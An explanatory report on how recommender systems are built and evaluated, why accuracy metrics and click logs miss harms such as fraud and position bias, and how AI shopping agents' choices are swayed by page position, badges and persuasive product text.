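# Failures of recommender systems that evaluations overlook, especially in high-stakes use

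## How recommender systems work and how they are tested

A recommender system is software that selects and orders a few options from a large set for a particular person. Shops use them to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and music, and social networks to fill a feed. Job boards use the same techniques to suggest vacancies, and researchers have adapted them to suggest schools and medicines, where a poor suggestion can harm someone's education or health.

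The field took shape in the 1990s with systems such as GroupLens (1994), which predicted which newsgroup articles a reader would like from the opinions of other readers. The Netflix Prize, a contest that opened in 2006, then drew many researchers into predicting film ratings accurately. Most researchers now work on choosing which few items to show and in what order. Testing has changed less, and they still judge a system mainly by how well its output agrees with what people did in the past. The usual scores don't measure whether people end up better off, so a system can fail them in many ways without its scores changing.

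### From catalogue to displayed list

A large platform cannot run its best model on every item each time someone opens a page, so engineers split the work into stages. Each stage handles fewer items than the last and spends more computation on each item. ByteDance, which created TikTok, gives typical numbers for its shopping service in *OneTrans-V2* (2026). A retrieval stage picks thousands of candidates from a catalogue on the order of a billion items. A scoring model that needs little computation cuts these to hundreds. A model that needs more computation then sets the final order, using detailed features of each product and its match with the user. The whole process takes a few hundred milliseconds.

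The retrieval stage can discard almost all the available options. *Synapse* (2026) describes an experimental job recommender that uses about 120,000 postings collected from LinkedIn. The system turns each posting and the job seeker's résumé into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It retrieves the 25 postings whose vectors are most similar to the résumé's, about one in 4,800, and re-ranks only those, using the full text. Re-ranking cannot recover a suitable job outside those 25. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software, likewise note that even a perfect re-ranker cannot recover a qualified candidate whom the retrieval stage missed.

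Recommendation lists reflect other goals besides relevance to the user. ByteDance ran a main retrieval model aimed at clicks and orders alongside others that promoted discovery or advertising. Its new design merges them into a single model with a setting that operators can adjust while the service is running to favour one business objective over another. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes a final re-ranking step in a typical pipeline, where operators adjust the list for diversity, fairness and revenue. Some newer systems replace the multi-stage pipeline with one model that generates recommendations. ByteDance's engineers kept separate stages because the later ones depend on detailed product features that such a model tends to leave out.

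The ordered list is then displayed on a page, where it might fill the whole screen or a small box on the home page or beneath a product description. The layout determines each option's exposure, meaning whether a person can see it and how prominently it appears. People also tend to pick options near the top partly because of their placement, an effect called position bias.

What people do next goes into a log. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, write each recorded interaction as

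$$r = (u, i, \tau),$$

where $u$ is the user, $i$ the item, and $\tau$ everything else on record about the event, such as the action, the time and the context. Some interactions state an opinion outright, as a star rating does. Far more of them are clicks, views and purchases, from which a preference has to be inferred. Logged data are records of this kind from a deployed system: what it showed and how people responded.

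Missing entries in the log are hard to interpret. Zhao and Wei point out that a job seeker who has not applied for a vacancy may never have seen it, may not have wanted it, may have thought the chances too slim, or may actually have been unsuited to it. Engineers who train a model on applications alone, and count every missing application as a rejection, treat these four cases as the same.

Engineers retrain the models on the new logs, so current recommendations help to produce the data behind later ones. Because of this feedback loop, logged data are never a neutral record of what people would have chosen from the full catalogue.

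### Offline evaluation, user studies and A/B tests

Offline evaluation means testing a system on logged data without showing its recommendations to anyone. Researchers hide part of the log, train the system on the rest, and check whether it ranks the hidden items near the top of its lists. They typically use 80% of the interactions for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. Dividing the log at random is easy, but it can let the system learn from choices a person made after the ones it has to predict, which it couldn't do in real use. Dividing the log by date avoids this problem.

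Such a test measures agreement with earlier behaviour. Mancino and colleagues spell out the two assumptions needed to treat this as a measure of quality, which are that past interactions are a reasonable stand-in for preferences and that a system that is better at predicting the hidden interactions also recommends better. Offline evaluation is attractive because it needs no volunteers or live website, and anyone with the same data can repeat it. Mancino and colleagues cite a survey by Zangerle and Bauer in which more than 70% of published studies relied on it.

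In a user study, people try a system under conditions the researcher controls, often doing tasks the researcher has set. The researcher can ask participants whether they trusted the recommendations, understood them or found them useful, which click logs don't record. But these studies are usually small and short, and people may behave differently when they know someone is watching.

An A/B test is a live experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a system and compares outcomes. Because assignment is random, a difference in behaviour between the groups can be attributed to the software, at least for the outcomes recorded during the test. Outsiders can rarely run one because it requires a working platform with many users. The choice of outcome matters as much as the randomisation. Bart Goethals, of the University of Antwerp and the recommendation company Froomle, notes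 in Bauer, Said and Zangerle's *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, the report of a 2024 seminar, that A/B tests often use the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click. He says this rate reflects short-term behaviour and does not always track even what the provider wants, which is generally added value such as revenue.

Some job sites have combined offline and live tests. In a 2017 research competition on data from Xing, a professional network, teams first had to pass a test on historical records. They then sent recommendations to real users and were scored on both the job seekers' interest and their suitability for the employer. Such results are stronger evidence than an offline score alone but, as Zhao and Wei note, they do not show how well anyone who got a job went on to perform in it. Zhao and Wei similarly caution that, in industrial tests generally,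 a rise in conversions is strong evidence that a system is useful to the marketplace under the conditions of the test, but does not by itself validate the selection decisions.

### Precision, recall and nDCG

Offline tests usually end in a number between 0 and 1 for each person, which researchers then average. Three such numbers dominate. Suppose that testers have marked each item as relevant or not, for instance because the person clicked it or applied for it. Let $rel_i$ be 1 if the item in place $i$ is relevant and 0 if it is not, and let $R$ be the number of relevant items for that person. Precision@k is the share of the first $k$ recommendations that are relevant, and recall@k is the share of the person's relevant options that appear among the first $k$:

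$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} rel_i \qquad\qquad \text{recall@}k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{k} rel_i$$

Neither changes if the first $k$ items swap places among themselves. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, does take order into account. It starts from the discounted cumulative gain (DCG), in which an item counts for less the further down it stands, and divides this by the DCG of the best possible order (the ideal DCG, or IDCG):

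$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

Testers who have finer judgements than yes or no can use grades, say from 0 to 3, in place of the ones and zeros.

For example, a job seeker might see a list of five vacancies. The second and fourth are the only relevant vacancies in the whole catalogue.

| Place | Relevant? | Weight, $1/\log_2(i+1)$ | Contribution to DCG |
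|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | no | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 5 | no | 0.387 | 0 |

Precision@5 is 2/5, or 0.4, and recall@5 is 1, since both relevant vacancies are on the list. DCG is 0.631 + 0.431 = 1.062. The best order would put the relevant vacancies in places 1 and 2, which gives an ideal DCG of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. The nDCG is therefore 1.062 / 1.631, or 0.65.

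If a fraudulent vacancy, posted to collect bank details or an advance "training fee", replaces the harmless but irrelevant one in first place, precision, recall and nDCG do not change. Neither vacancy is relevant, so both contribute zero. The list is much worse for the job seeker, though, because the fraudulent vacancy is in the most prominent place.

The score can even go up if the fraudulent vacancy is well written, the job seeker clicks it, and the testers count clicks as signs of relevance. The list then has three "relevant" items, in places 1, 2 and 4. DCG rises to 2.062 against an ideal of 2.131, and nDCG rises from 0.65 to 0.97.

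An overlooked failure is a harm that can grow while the reported score stays the same or improves. This includes fraud, but also any other harm that the score leaves out, such as the danger of a bad item, the harm to people who never saw a good one, or harm that occurs after the click.

A tester could fix part of the problem by changing the labels. Grading the fraudulent vacancy −1 in the original example lowers nDCG from 0.65 to 0.04. But someone must first find out that the vacancy is fraudulent, which click logs don't record. Someone must also judge how harmful fraud is compared with a missed opportunity, and no ranking formula supplies that judgement.

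*Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval and Explainable AI* (Al Awad and Omar, 2026) applies these measures to a job recommender tested on 31,262 LinkedIn postings. It reports a precision@10 of 0.8032 and an nDCG@10 of 0.9496. On average, about eight of the first ten postings counted as relevant, and their order was nearly the best possible. The system matched job titles, locations, seniority and similar fields and used no history of user behaviour, so the two figures don't measure whether anyone applied, was qualified or got the job.

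### What researchers usually measure

In 2011 the recommender-systems researcher Xavier Amatriain wrote a blog post arguing that his field was doing it all wrong. One of his complaints was that researchers treated star ratings as evenly spaced, as though the step from one star to two equalled the step from four to five. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, argue that little of substance has changed since. Researchers have largely moved from measuring rating errors to measuring precision, recall and nDCG, but they still tune systems to fit historical datasets. The three write that such tests reward a system for finding items the user had already found, when the point of a recommendation is to help people find better ones.

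In an essay they call provocative, Said and colleagues report that 32% of evaluation-focused papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. The figures come from *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation*, a review by Bauer, Zangerle and Said (2024), who searched conference and journal papers from 2017 to 2022 and kept 57 that dealt with evaluation methods. Eighteen of the 57 used one metric, and 42 used three or fewer, but those 42 include ten that used none, most of them literature surveys. Without those ten, 18 of 47 papers (38%) used one metric and 32 of 47 (68%) used one to three, so it is still true that most used few metrics.

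Thirty-eight of the papers ran offline experiments, twelve ran user studies and six ran online experiments. Precision appeared in 22 papers, nDCG in 20 and recall in 17. Measures of qualities other than accuracy, such as novelty or fairness, were rare. Item coverage, the share of the catalogue that a system ever recommends, was the only such measure in the combinations of metrics that appeared in at least three papers.

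Bauer and colleagues warn that their counts do not describe recommender systems research as a whole, because they excluded papers that only test a new model. Specialists in evaluation may measure more widely than other researchers, but the counts cannot confirm this. Using several metrics does not guarantee a broad evaluation either. Precision, recall and nDCG are all calculated from the same relevance labels, and in the five-vacancy example none of them detects the fraud.

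The datasets in these papers, like their metrics, cover a narrow range. The 57 papers used MovieLens, a family of datasets of film ratings, 32 times, and 24 papers used Amazon product reviews. The datasets used in three or more papers covered films, music, products, local businesses and scientific articles. A dataset from the job site Xing appeared once. Much of what researchers know about testing recommender systems therefore comes from uses in which a bad suggestion wastes a few hours or a little money.

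### What makes a setting high-stakes

A high-stakes setting is one in which a poor recommendation can seriously affect health, income, education, safety or civic life. The stakes depend on how the software is used, since the same program could rank films or job vacancies. They also depend on how much the recommendation controls the decision. A list of jobs that someone browses alongside other sources is less consequential than a shortlist given to a recruiter who considers no one else.

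The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It regulates systems according to the risks they pose, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline explains, and lists certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as high-risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that not every system in those sectors qualifies. The legal category is narrower than the one defined above, and a recommendation can do serious harm even if the system that made it is not legally high-risk. Amendments made in 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

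High stakes also make testing harder, because the outcomes that matter are rarer than clicks and take longer to observe. A job site collects thousands of clicks within hours, but Zhao and Wei observe that offers and hires are sparse and delayed. It takes even longer to learn whether someone stays in the job or does well in it. An operator who wants to evaluate a new version of the system quickly will therefore rely on clicks.

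## How position and page design change what people choose

Because of position bias, an operator who judges a recommender system by its clicks needs to know how many of those clicks the layout caused. Researchers have studied this by modelling what people look at and by shuffling lists to see how behaviour changes.

### The examination model

The simplest model treats a click as two events: the person looks at an option, and then finds it appealing. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, applies it to Thumbtack, a website where customers look for plumbers, dog walkers and other professionals. In simplified notation,

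$$P(\text{click on option } i \text{ in place } k) = e_k \times a_i,$$

where $e_k$ is the probability that the person examines place $k$, and $a_i$ is the probability that option $i$ appeals to someone who has examined it. The model assumes that examination depends only on the place, and appeal only on the option and what the person is looking for.

Suppose that two vacancies are equally appealing, with $a = 0.2$, and that job seekers examine the first place with probability 0.9 and a lower place with probability 0.3. The vacancy in first place gets clicks at a rate of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the other at a rate of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. An engineer who measures quality by click rate will conclude that the first vacancy is three times as good, although swapping the two would reverse the result. Even a vacancy with an appeal of only 0.1 would get clicks at a rate of 0.09 in first place, more than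 the 0.06 that the better vacancy gets in the lower place.

The same mistake affects offline scores based on clicks, where a new system can raise its nDCG by reproducing the old order. Engineers who know how likely users are to examine each position can correct for this by dividing click rates by those probabilities. For example, click rates of 0.18 and 0.06 at positions with examination probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 both become 0.2. Methods that reweight logged data use this idea.

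The division works only if an option's place does not affect its appeal. People may trust the site to put the best options first, and so judge the top ones more favourably, an effect researchers call trust bias. If trust raises the appeal of the first vacancy from 0.2 to 0.3, its click rate becomes 0.27. Dividing by 0.9 then gives 0.3 instead of 0.2, so the estimate still includes appeal that came from the vacancy's place.

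Thumbtack's data suggest that position affects whom customers contact even among listings that have appeared on their screens. The company records how far people scroll, so Demsyn-Jones could identify searches where at least ten professionals had appeared on the customer's screen. In those searches, contacts still fell more steeply down the list than the company's own estimate of the professionals' quality did. Trust in the ranking could explain the gap, but so could inattention, because people can scroll past a listing without considering it. Customers also didn't always work down the list, since about 30% of those who contacted exactly two professionals contacted the lower-ranked one first. Thumbtack still adopted the simple model, and the ranking systems it built with the resulting corrections improved its marketplace results.

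### The Expedia experiment

Better options tend to appear nearer the top of a list, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from the effect of quality in ordinary logs. The travel website Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order, so position did not depend on quality. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, used this data to measure how position affects searches and purchases.

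The data cover 166,036 hotel searches between November 2012 and June 2013. Customers saw hotels in random order in 31% of the searches and in Expedia's usual ranking in the rest. The online appendix to Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* confirms that the order was random. Hotels near the top of the usual ranking had more stars, better reviews and better locations, while quality in the random lists was about the same from top to bottom.

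In the 2016 dissertation *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu treated a click on a hotel as an inspection, because it opened a page with more pictures and guests' reviews. People inspected hotels near the top of the list far more often, even when the order was random. The click rate for hotels in the first five places was about 6 percentage points higher than for similar hotels below twentieth place. Once someone had clicked on a hotel, however, its place in the list made no detectable difference to whether that person booked it.

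In the appendix's estimates, moving a hotel down ten places cut the odds of a click by about 38%. The same move had an estimated effect close to zero on the odds of a booking after a click, and the margin of error rules out a change of more than about 4% either way. Hotels near the top still got more bookings overall, because more people clicked on them.

Ursu also expressed the effect in money, using a model in which a traveller weighs the expected benefit of inspecting another hotel against the effort of doing so. The average position effect was $1.92. Earlier estimates, from data without random ordering, were generally higher, and one reached $35. Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click. An analyst with data only from that ranking could wrongly conclude that a high position persuades people to book, when the hotels there were simply better.

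This finding limits how far rank can be said to control choice. A high position on Expedia made people more likely to open a hotel's page, but no more likely to book it once they had. A study summarised by CEPR, a network of economists, found the same pattern with online product recommendations. These made people more likely to consider a product, but did not otherwise affect which of the considered products they chose.

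People can reject a poor option only if they can see what is wrong with it when they inspect it. Hotel guests leave reviews, but the page for a fraudulent job vacancy may contain no sign of the fraud. In that case, a high ranking could do much more harm than it did on Expedia.

The data Expedia released omit searches without a click and include a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that neither choice distorts the comparison between positions. However, people who clicked far down the list had chosen to keep looking and may have been keener to book, which could hide some persuasive effect of the top positions.

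### Effort and trust

People might favour the top of a list because looking further takes effort, or because they expect the best options to be there. If a platform starts putting worse options first, people can learn to stop trusting the top places, but the effort of scrolling may still keep them from looking further.

Ursu concluded that effort was responsible, based on how Expedia placed some advertisements. Expedia often reserved certain places, such as the fifth, for an advertisement offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. The advertisement pushed the next hotel down the page without changing its rank among the hotels, and people clicked that hotel less. The inference assumes that people judge a hotel by its rank among the hotels. If they judge it by its place on the page instead, the advertisement could also lower their expectations of the hotel.

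*Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The 961 participants each chose one product from a list of ten, and repeated the task ten times with new products. Each product carried two bonuses, which counted towards a cash payment. One was visible in the list, and the other appeared only after a click that cost one point. Two groups saw the products in random order, but only one was told so. For a third group, products with larger hidden bonuses tended to be nearer the top, which participants had to discover for themselves.

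Even people who knew the order was random favoured products near the top. Moving a product down one place reduced its chance of inspection by about as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus, which averaged 20 points. Trust in the ranking cannot explain this, so effort or attention must play a part. In the group with the informative order, moving down one place had the same effect as losing 0.55 points, and participants got better at finding large hidden bonuses as they learned to trust the ranking.

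In a second experiment, Fong and colleagues switched from an informative order to a random one partway through without telling participants, who kept favouring the top items for several rounds. A company that briefly and secretly shuffles its lists would see the same behaviour, and could attribute it to the effort of looking further down the list rather than to leftover trust in the old order.

Treating the whole position effect as effort can distort predictions of harm. Fong and colleagues modelled a platform that moves the two worst products for the consumer into the top two places. Under that assumption, they predicted a 3.3% loss in consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. The predicted loss fell to 0.84% when they allowed for learning. The smaller figure may be too optimistic for high-stakes uses, because participants had repeated attempts and saw their payoffs at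 once. Someone choosing a school or a job has few attempts and may wait years to find out how good the choice was.

### Badges, advertisements and the number of options

Page design can change choices even when the order stays the same. *One Badge, Many Winners* (Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht) describes a 27-day experiment with 598,772 users of a website for hiring freelancers. An algorithm identified about 1.2% of services as high-quality. Users randomly assigned to the treatment group saw a badge on those services, while the control group saw the same services, prices and ranking without badges. Among users who encountered a badge, clicks on the endorsed services rose by 25% and orders by 40.6%.

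The badge also reduced clicks and orders for services without one if they were in the same row as an endorsed service, or in the row directly above or below. Services further away gained, apparently because the badge improved people's opinion of the whole site, and total orders rose by 3.1%. In a click log, the neighbouring services would appear to have become less appealing, although they had not changed.

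Badges may matter less on a crowded page. In *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail*, Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026) displayed, hid or moved the "Amazon's Choice" badge while people shopped. Displaying it tended to increase clicks and additions to the basket, but the estimates were imprecise. The badge competed with search rank, delivery offers and other signals.

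In healthcare, a badge that brings doctors more paying patients can harm patients who rely on free care. Zhan, Zhang and Fu (2024), in *Information Disclosure via Platform Endorsement in Online Healthcare*, studied Haodf, a Chinese website that offers paid consultations with doctors and free ones for underprivileged patients. They compared 156 doctors who received their first "Good Doctor of the Year" badge in 2019 with a weighted combination of doctors who had never had one. The badge led to 19.7% more paid consultations and an 8.7% rise in prices. Free consultations by the endorsed doctors fell by 35.2%, or about 27,000 a year.

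The fall was concentrated among doctors who had previously given the most free consultations. They tended not to raise their prices much, so demand for their paid services grew and left them less time. Reviews, repeat consultations and waiting times did not change significantly. A platform that tracked only these measures and its revenue would have judged the badge a success. Haodf did not award badges at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment's, although other statistical methods gave similar results.

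Paid placement can also change what people believe about a product. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* describes an experiment in a simulated online shop that randomly varied whether people saw a display advertisement, what it said and what the product cost. Advertisements changed people's beliefs about price and quality even when the wording revealed neither, which in turn affected what people searched for and bought. Most of the advertisements' effect came from making the product more visible. The experiment did not vary the word "sponsored", so it does not show how wary that label would make people.

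The number of options also affects what people choose. In a field experiment with 1.6 million shoppers, *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* found that recommending more products made people more likely to buy something up to a point, and less likely after that. Recall@k can never fall as $k$ grows, because lengthening a list doesn't remove any relevant options. A designer who lengthened a list to improve recall could therefore make it less useful.

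The examination model also misses the effects of defaults and decoys. A default is the option that takes effect unless the person picks another, such as a dose already filled in on a prescribing screen. Someone can end up with it without examining it. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than another shown near it and makes that other option look better. Suppose a job seeker is torn between a job that pays £30,000 with two days a week at home and one that pays £27,000 with four. Adding a third that pays £29,000 with two days at home may lead them to choose the first, because it pays more than the third for the same number of days at home.

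In the examination model, the third post cannot change the appeal of the first. Precision, recall and nDCG don't measure the decoy's influence either, and if clicks are the labels, the first post will count as more relevant. The Expedia and freelance experiments varied neither defaults nor decoys, so their effect sizes don't show how strongly either affects choices in recommender systems.

### How commercial interests affect prominence

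A platform can earn money from its control over which items are prominent. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) compare independent advice with fifteen other objectives that can shape a platform's recommendations. These include selling its own products, charging for placement, collecting data about preferences and keeping people on the site. Some, such as safety and the public interest, may benefit users.

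Commercial interests can enter through the score that sets the order. In a second paper, Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, consider the rule

$$s_i = v_i - \alpha p_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the estimated value of offer $i$ to the user, $p_i$ is its price, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the price counts against it. Suppose a training course is worth £1,000 to a job seeker and costs £600, while another is worth £1,100 and costs £900. With $\alpha = 0$, the second course ranks first. With $\alpha = 1$, the first course does, because it leaves the job seeker £400 better off instead of £200. A website that takes a 10% commission earns £90 from the second course and £60 from the first, so it has a reason to ignore price.

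Ignoring price does not prove a selfish motive, however. If the two courses cost the same to provide, the second creates more value for the buyer and seller together. Amazon's badges are similarly ambiguous. In 50 days of search results, Lill and colleagues found that the badges went disproportionately to products that Amazon sold or delivered, but also to products with lower prices and higher ratings. Franck and Peitz stress that differences in prominence do not by themselves show why a platform favoured an offer or whether doing so harmed anyone.

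The platform's interests and the user's can also overlap. Greminger (2021), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, used the Expedia data to model rankings designed to maximise revenue. Cheaper hotels, and those with other attractive features, gained more from a high position. The examination model similarly predicts larger gains for more appealing options. Raising the chance of examination from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.12 to the click rate of an option with an appeal of 0.2, and 0.24 if the appeal is 0.4. Filling the top positions with expensive hotels would therefore reduce Expedia's bookings.

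In Greminger's model, the revenue-based rankings earned up to 14.93% more than a random order. They also raised consumer welfare by up to 0.92%, close to the 0.98% achieved by the best possible ranking for consumers. The result assumes that Expedia takes a share of the price and treats hotels alike. It gives less reason to expect that revenue-based rankings would benefit consumers on a platform that earns far more from one supplier than another, or that sells its own products alongside its competitors' products.

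### What randomising the order can detect

A platform can randomise the order of options to measure how much position on the page changes clicks and purchases, separately from the quality of the options that usually appear there. In the example of the two courses, it could find out how many extra sales the more expensive course gets from being listed first. The test would not show why the website put that course first, or whether its buyers would have been better off with the cheaper one. It also provides no information about suitable options that the retrieval stage left out.

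A test that shuffles existing offers also holds their prices fixed. If a website began to rank courses by value minus price, providers would have a reason to charge less, and learners could gain in ways the test would not measure. Franck and Peitz warn that accounting for such responses can turn an estimated benefit into a harm, or the reverse.

Shuffling a list can itself change how people behave. Demsyn-Jones points out that customers who notice a senseless order may stop trusting the ranking and search differently, so the test would measure behaviour that the normal page would not produce. Thumbtack therefore swapped only one pair of neighbouring professionals in each list it tested. This harmed the quality of the lists less and gave customers little reason to change their habits, but it measures position effects only while people still trust the ranking. To learn what happens after trust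 adjusts, Fong and colleagues recommend running experiments until people have fully learned the new order, or asking them what they believe about it. A long test of a deliberately poor order may be tolerable for hotels, but it could injure people looking for medicines or emergency services.

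## How position and labels sway AI shopping agents

An AI shopping agent is software that searches an online shop, chooses a product for someone and sometimes buys it. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions and often read images. The shop's recommender system still selects and orders the options, but the agent picks one, and the person may see only the result.

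Delegating a purchase to an AI agent removes a safeguard. On Expedia, people who clicked a highly ranked hotel could still reject it after reading its page, but someone who tells an agent to buy toothpaste may never see the products it passed over. Experiments with simulated shops have found that many agents favour certain positions on a page. The effort of scrolling can't explain a preference for the top, because a program can very easily read one more listing.

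### The ACES experiments

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, describes ACES, a mock online shop for measuring how each feature of a page affects an agent's choice. The main experiments ran in August 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models.

In each trial, the shop displayed eight products of one kind, such as mousepads or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and instructions to find a good one for a typical person, then put one product in the basket. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the positions, randomly altered prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random products. They tested each model on about 4,000 scenarios, 500 for each of eight product categories.

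To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model, a standard formula for choices from a set:

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{U_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{U_j}}$$

Here $U_i$ is a score that adds up contributions from product $i$'s position, tags, price, rating, reviews and identity. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to the score. If two products are identical except that one is in the top row and the other is directly below it, the other contributions cancel, and the agent is $e^{1.224}$, or about 3.4, times as likely to choose the upper one.

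The other coefficients convert the same way. In this table, 1 means no effect. Each row is compared with the bottom row, each column with the fourth column, and each tag with having no tag.

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| First column | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Second column | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Third column | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
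| "Sponsored" tag | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the second and third, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was least likely to choose from the second. Thumbtack corrected for position with one set of numbers for its human customers, but a shop cannot do the same for these agents because no position was best for all of them.

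The "Overall Pick" tag had a large effect even though the researchers assigned it at random. It would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag would lower that 10% chance to between 8% and 9%. This estimate holds position fixed, so an advertiser who pays for a place in the top row could still gain overall.

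Position effects also appeared when the researchers supplied the products as a plain text list, so they did not come only from how the models read screenshots. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 7.5 times as likely to choose the first item as an identical one in eighth place, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third item.

### Instructions, model updates and rewritten titles

In September 2025, the ACES researchers tried to reduce position bias by telling agents to disregard position. The top-row advantage fell slightly, from 3.5 to 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

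Adding that the user was price-sensitive did more. The "Overall Pick" tag then had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and its effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash was much smaller than before. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were still nearly twice as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one below it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came to favour the bottom row slightly. A clear user preference can therefore override a badge, but it doesn't reliably remove position bias.

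An update to the model can change which products sell even if the shop changes nothing. During the project, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished one. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the finished version was 1.8 times as likely to choose from the top row. The most-chosen office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. An operator who saw only the sales records might conclude that shoppers' tastes had shifted.

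Sellers can influence agents too. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a product's features and its competitors' sales, and asked it to improve the product's title without inventing anything. The new title made no detectable difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and buying agent, but in the rest the effect was sometimes large. One mousepad's new title put its size and material near the front, and its share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. The gain was about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and too small to distinguish from chance with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

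### Choices between two products

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Each agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to add one product to the basket. The researchers varied which page came first and sometimes inserted a line of text, such as a claim that a product was a best seller.

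The product pairs came in three sets: ordinary pairs that differed in price and rating, pairs with equal ratings, and pairs with equal ratings and prices. Only four of the 17 models showed a statistically significant order effect in the ordinary pairs, compared with 13 when both ratings and prices were equal. Order seems to have been largely a tie-breaker, although GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, favoured the first product by about 90 percentage points in all three sets.

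Of the 13 models with an order effect in the equal pairs, 12 favoured the product they viewed second. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 12, was 23.5 percentage points less likely to choose a product when that product came first. In ACES, it had strongly favoured the top row. Position bias therefore depends on how the options are presented as well as on the model, and a bias measured in one layout may point in the opposite direction in another.

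For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each from the ordinary pairs. The inserted text raised their chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points on average, against 30.7 for GPT-4o and 37.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. A higher rating raised that chance by 5 points for people and by 30 to 80 for most models. The order effect in people, 4 points, was too small to distinguish from zero, as were most of the agents' order effects in those pairs. Cherep and colleagues have no human results for the equal pairs, where the agents' order effects were strongest. The evidence that agents respond more strongly than people is therefore clearer for ratings and persuasive text than for order.

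The researchers also gave agents a sentence about the user. An expert recommendation lost nearly all its influence when the sentence described the user as distrusting experts. When it described the user as highly valuing expert recommendations, agents followed the recommendation almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. A user who mentions one priority may therefore get a choice that neglects all the others.

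### Measuring influence as a price difference

Once an agent chooses the labelled product almost every time, counting its choices cannot distinguish a strong label from a weak one. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured influence in money instead.

An agent saw two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and one description contained an extra sentence. The researchers then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. They placed it first in half the trials, and each product in a pair carried the sentence equally often. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the agent chose the product with the sentence at a price premium of $g$, the price-equivalent is

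$$PE = \text{the smallest } g \text{ for which } S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A sentence with a price-equivalent of 13% lets a seller charge about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones before the agent chooses it no more than half the time. These are the results for headphones with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that served as the reference:

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
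|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the pointless sentence about a serial number appears to sway the agent as much as the claim about sales. But a small price increase cancels its advantage, while it takes a much larger one to cancel that of the sales claim. In the last two rows, the order reverses. The agent chose the product described as scarce more often when prices were equal, but the sentence about buyers keeping the product had a price-equivalent about 14 times as large, though both sentences conveyed the same fact.

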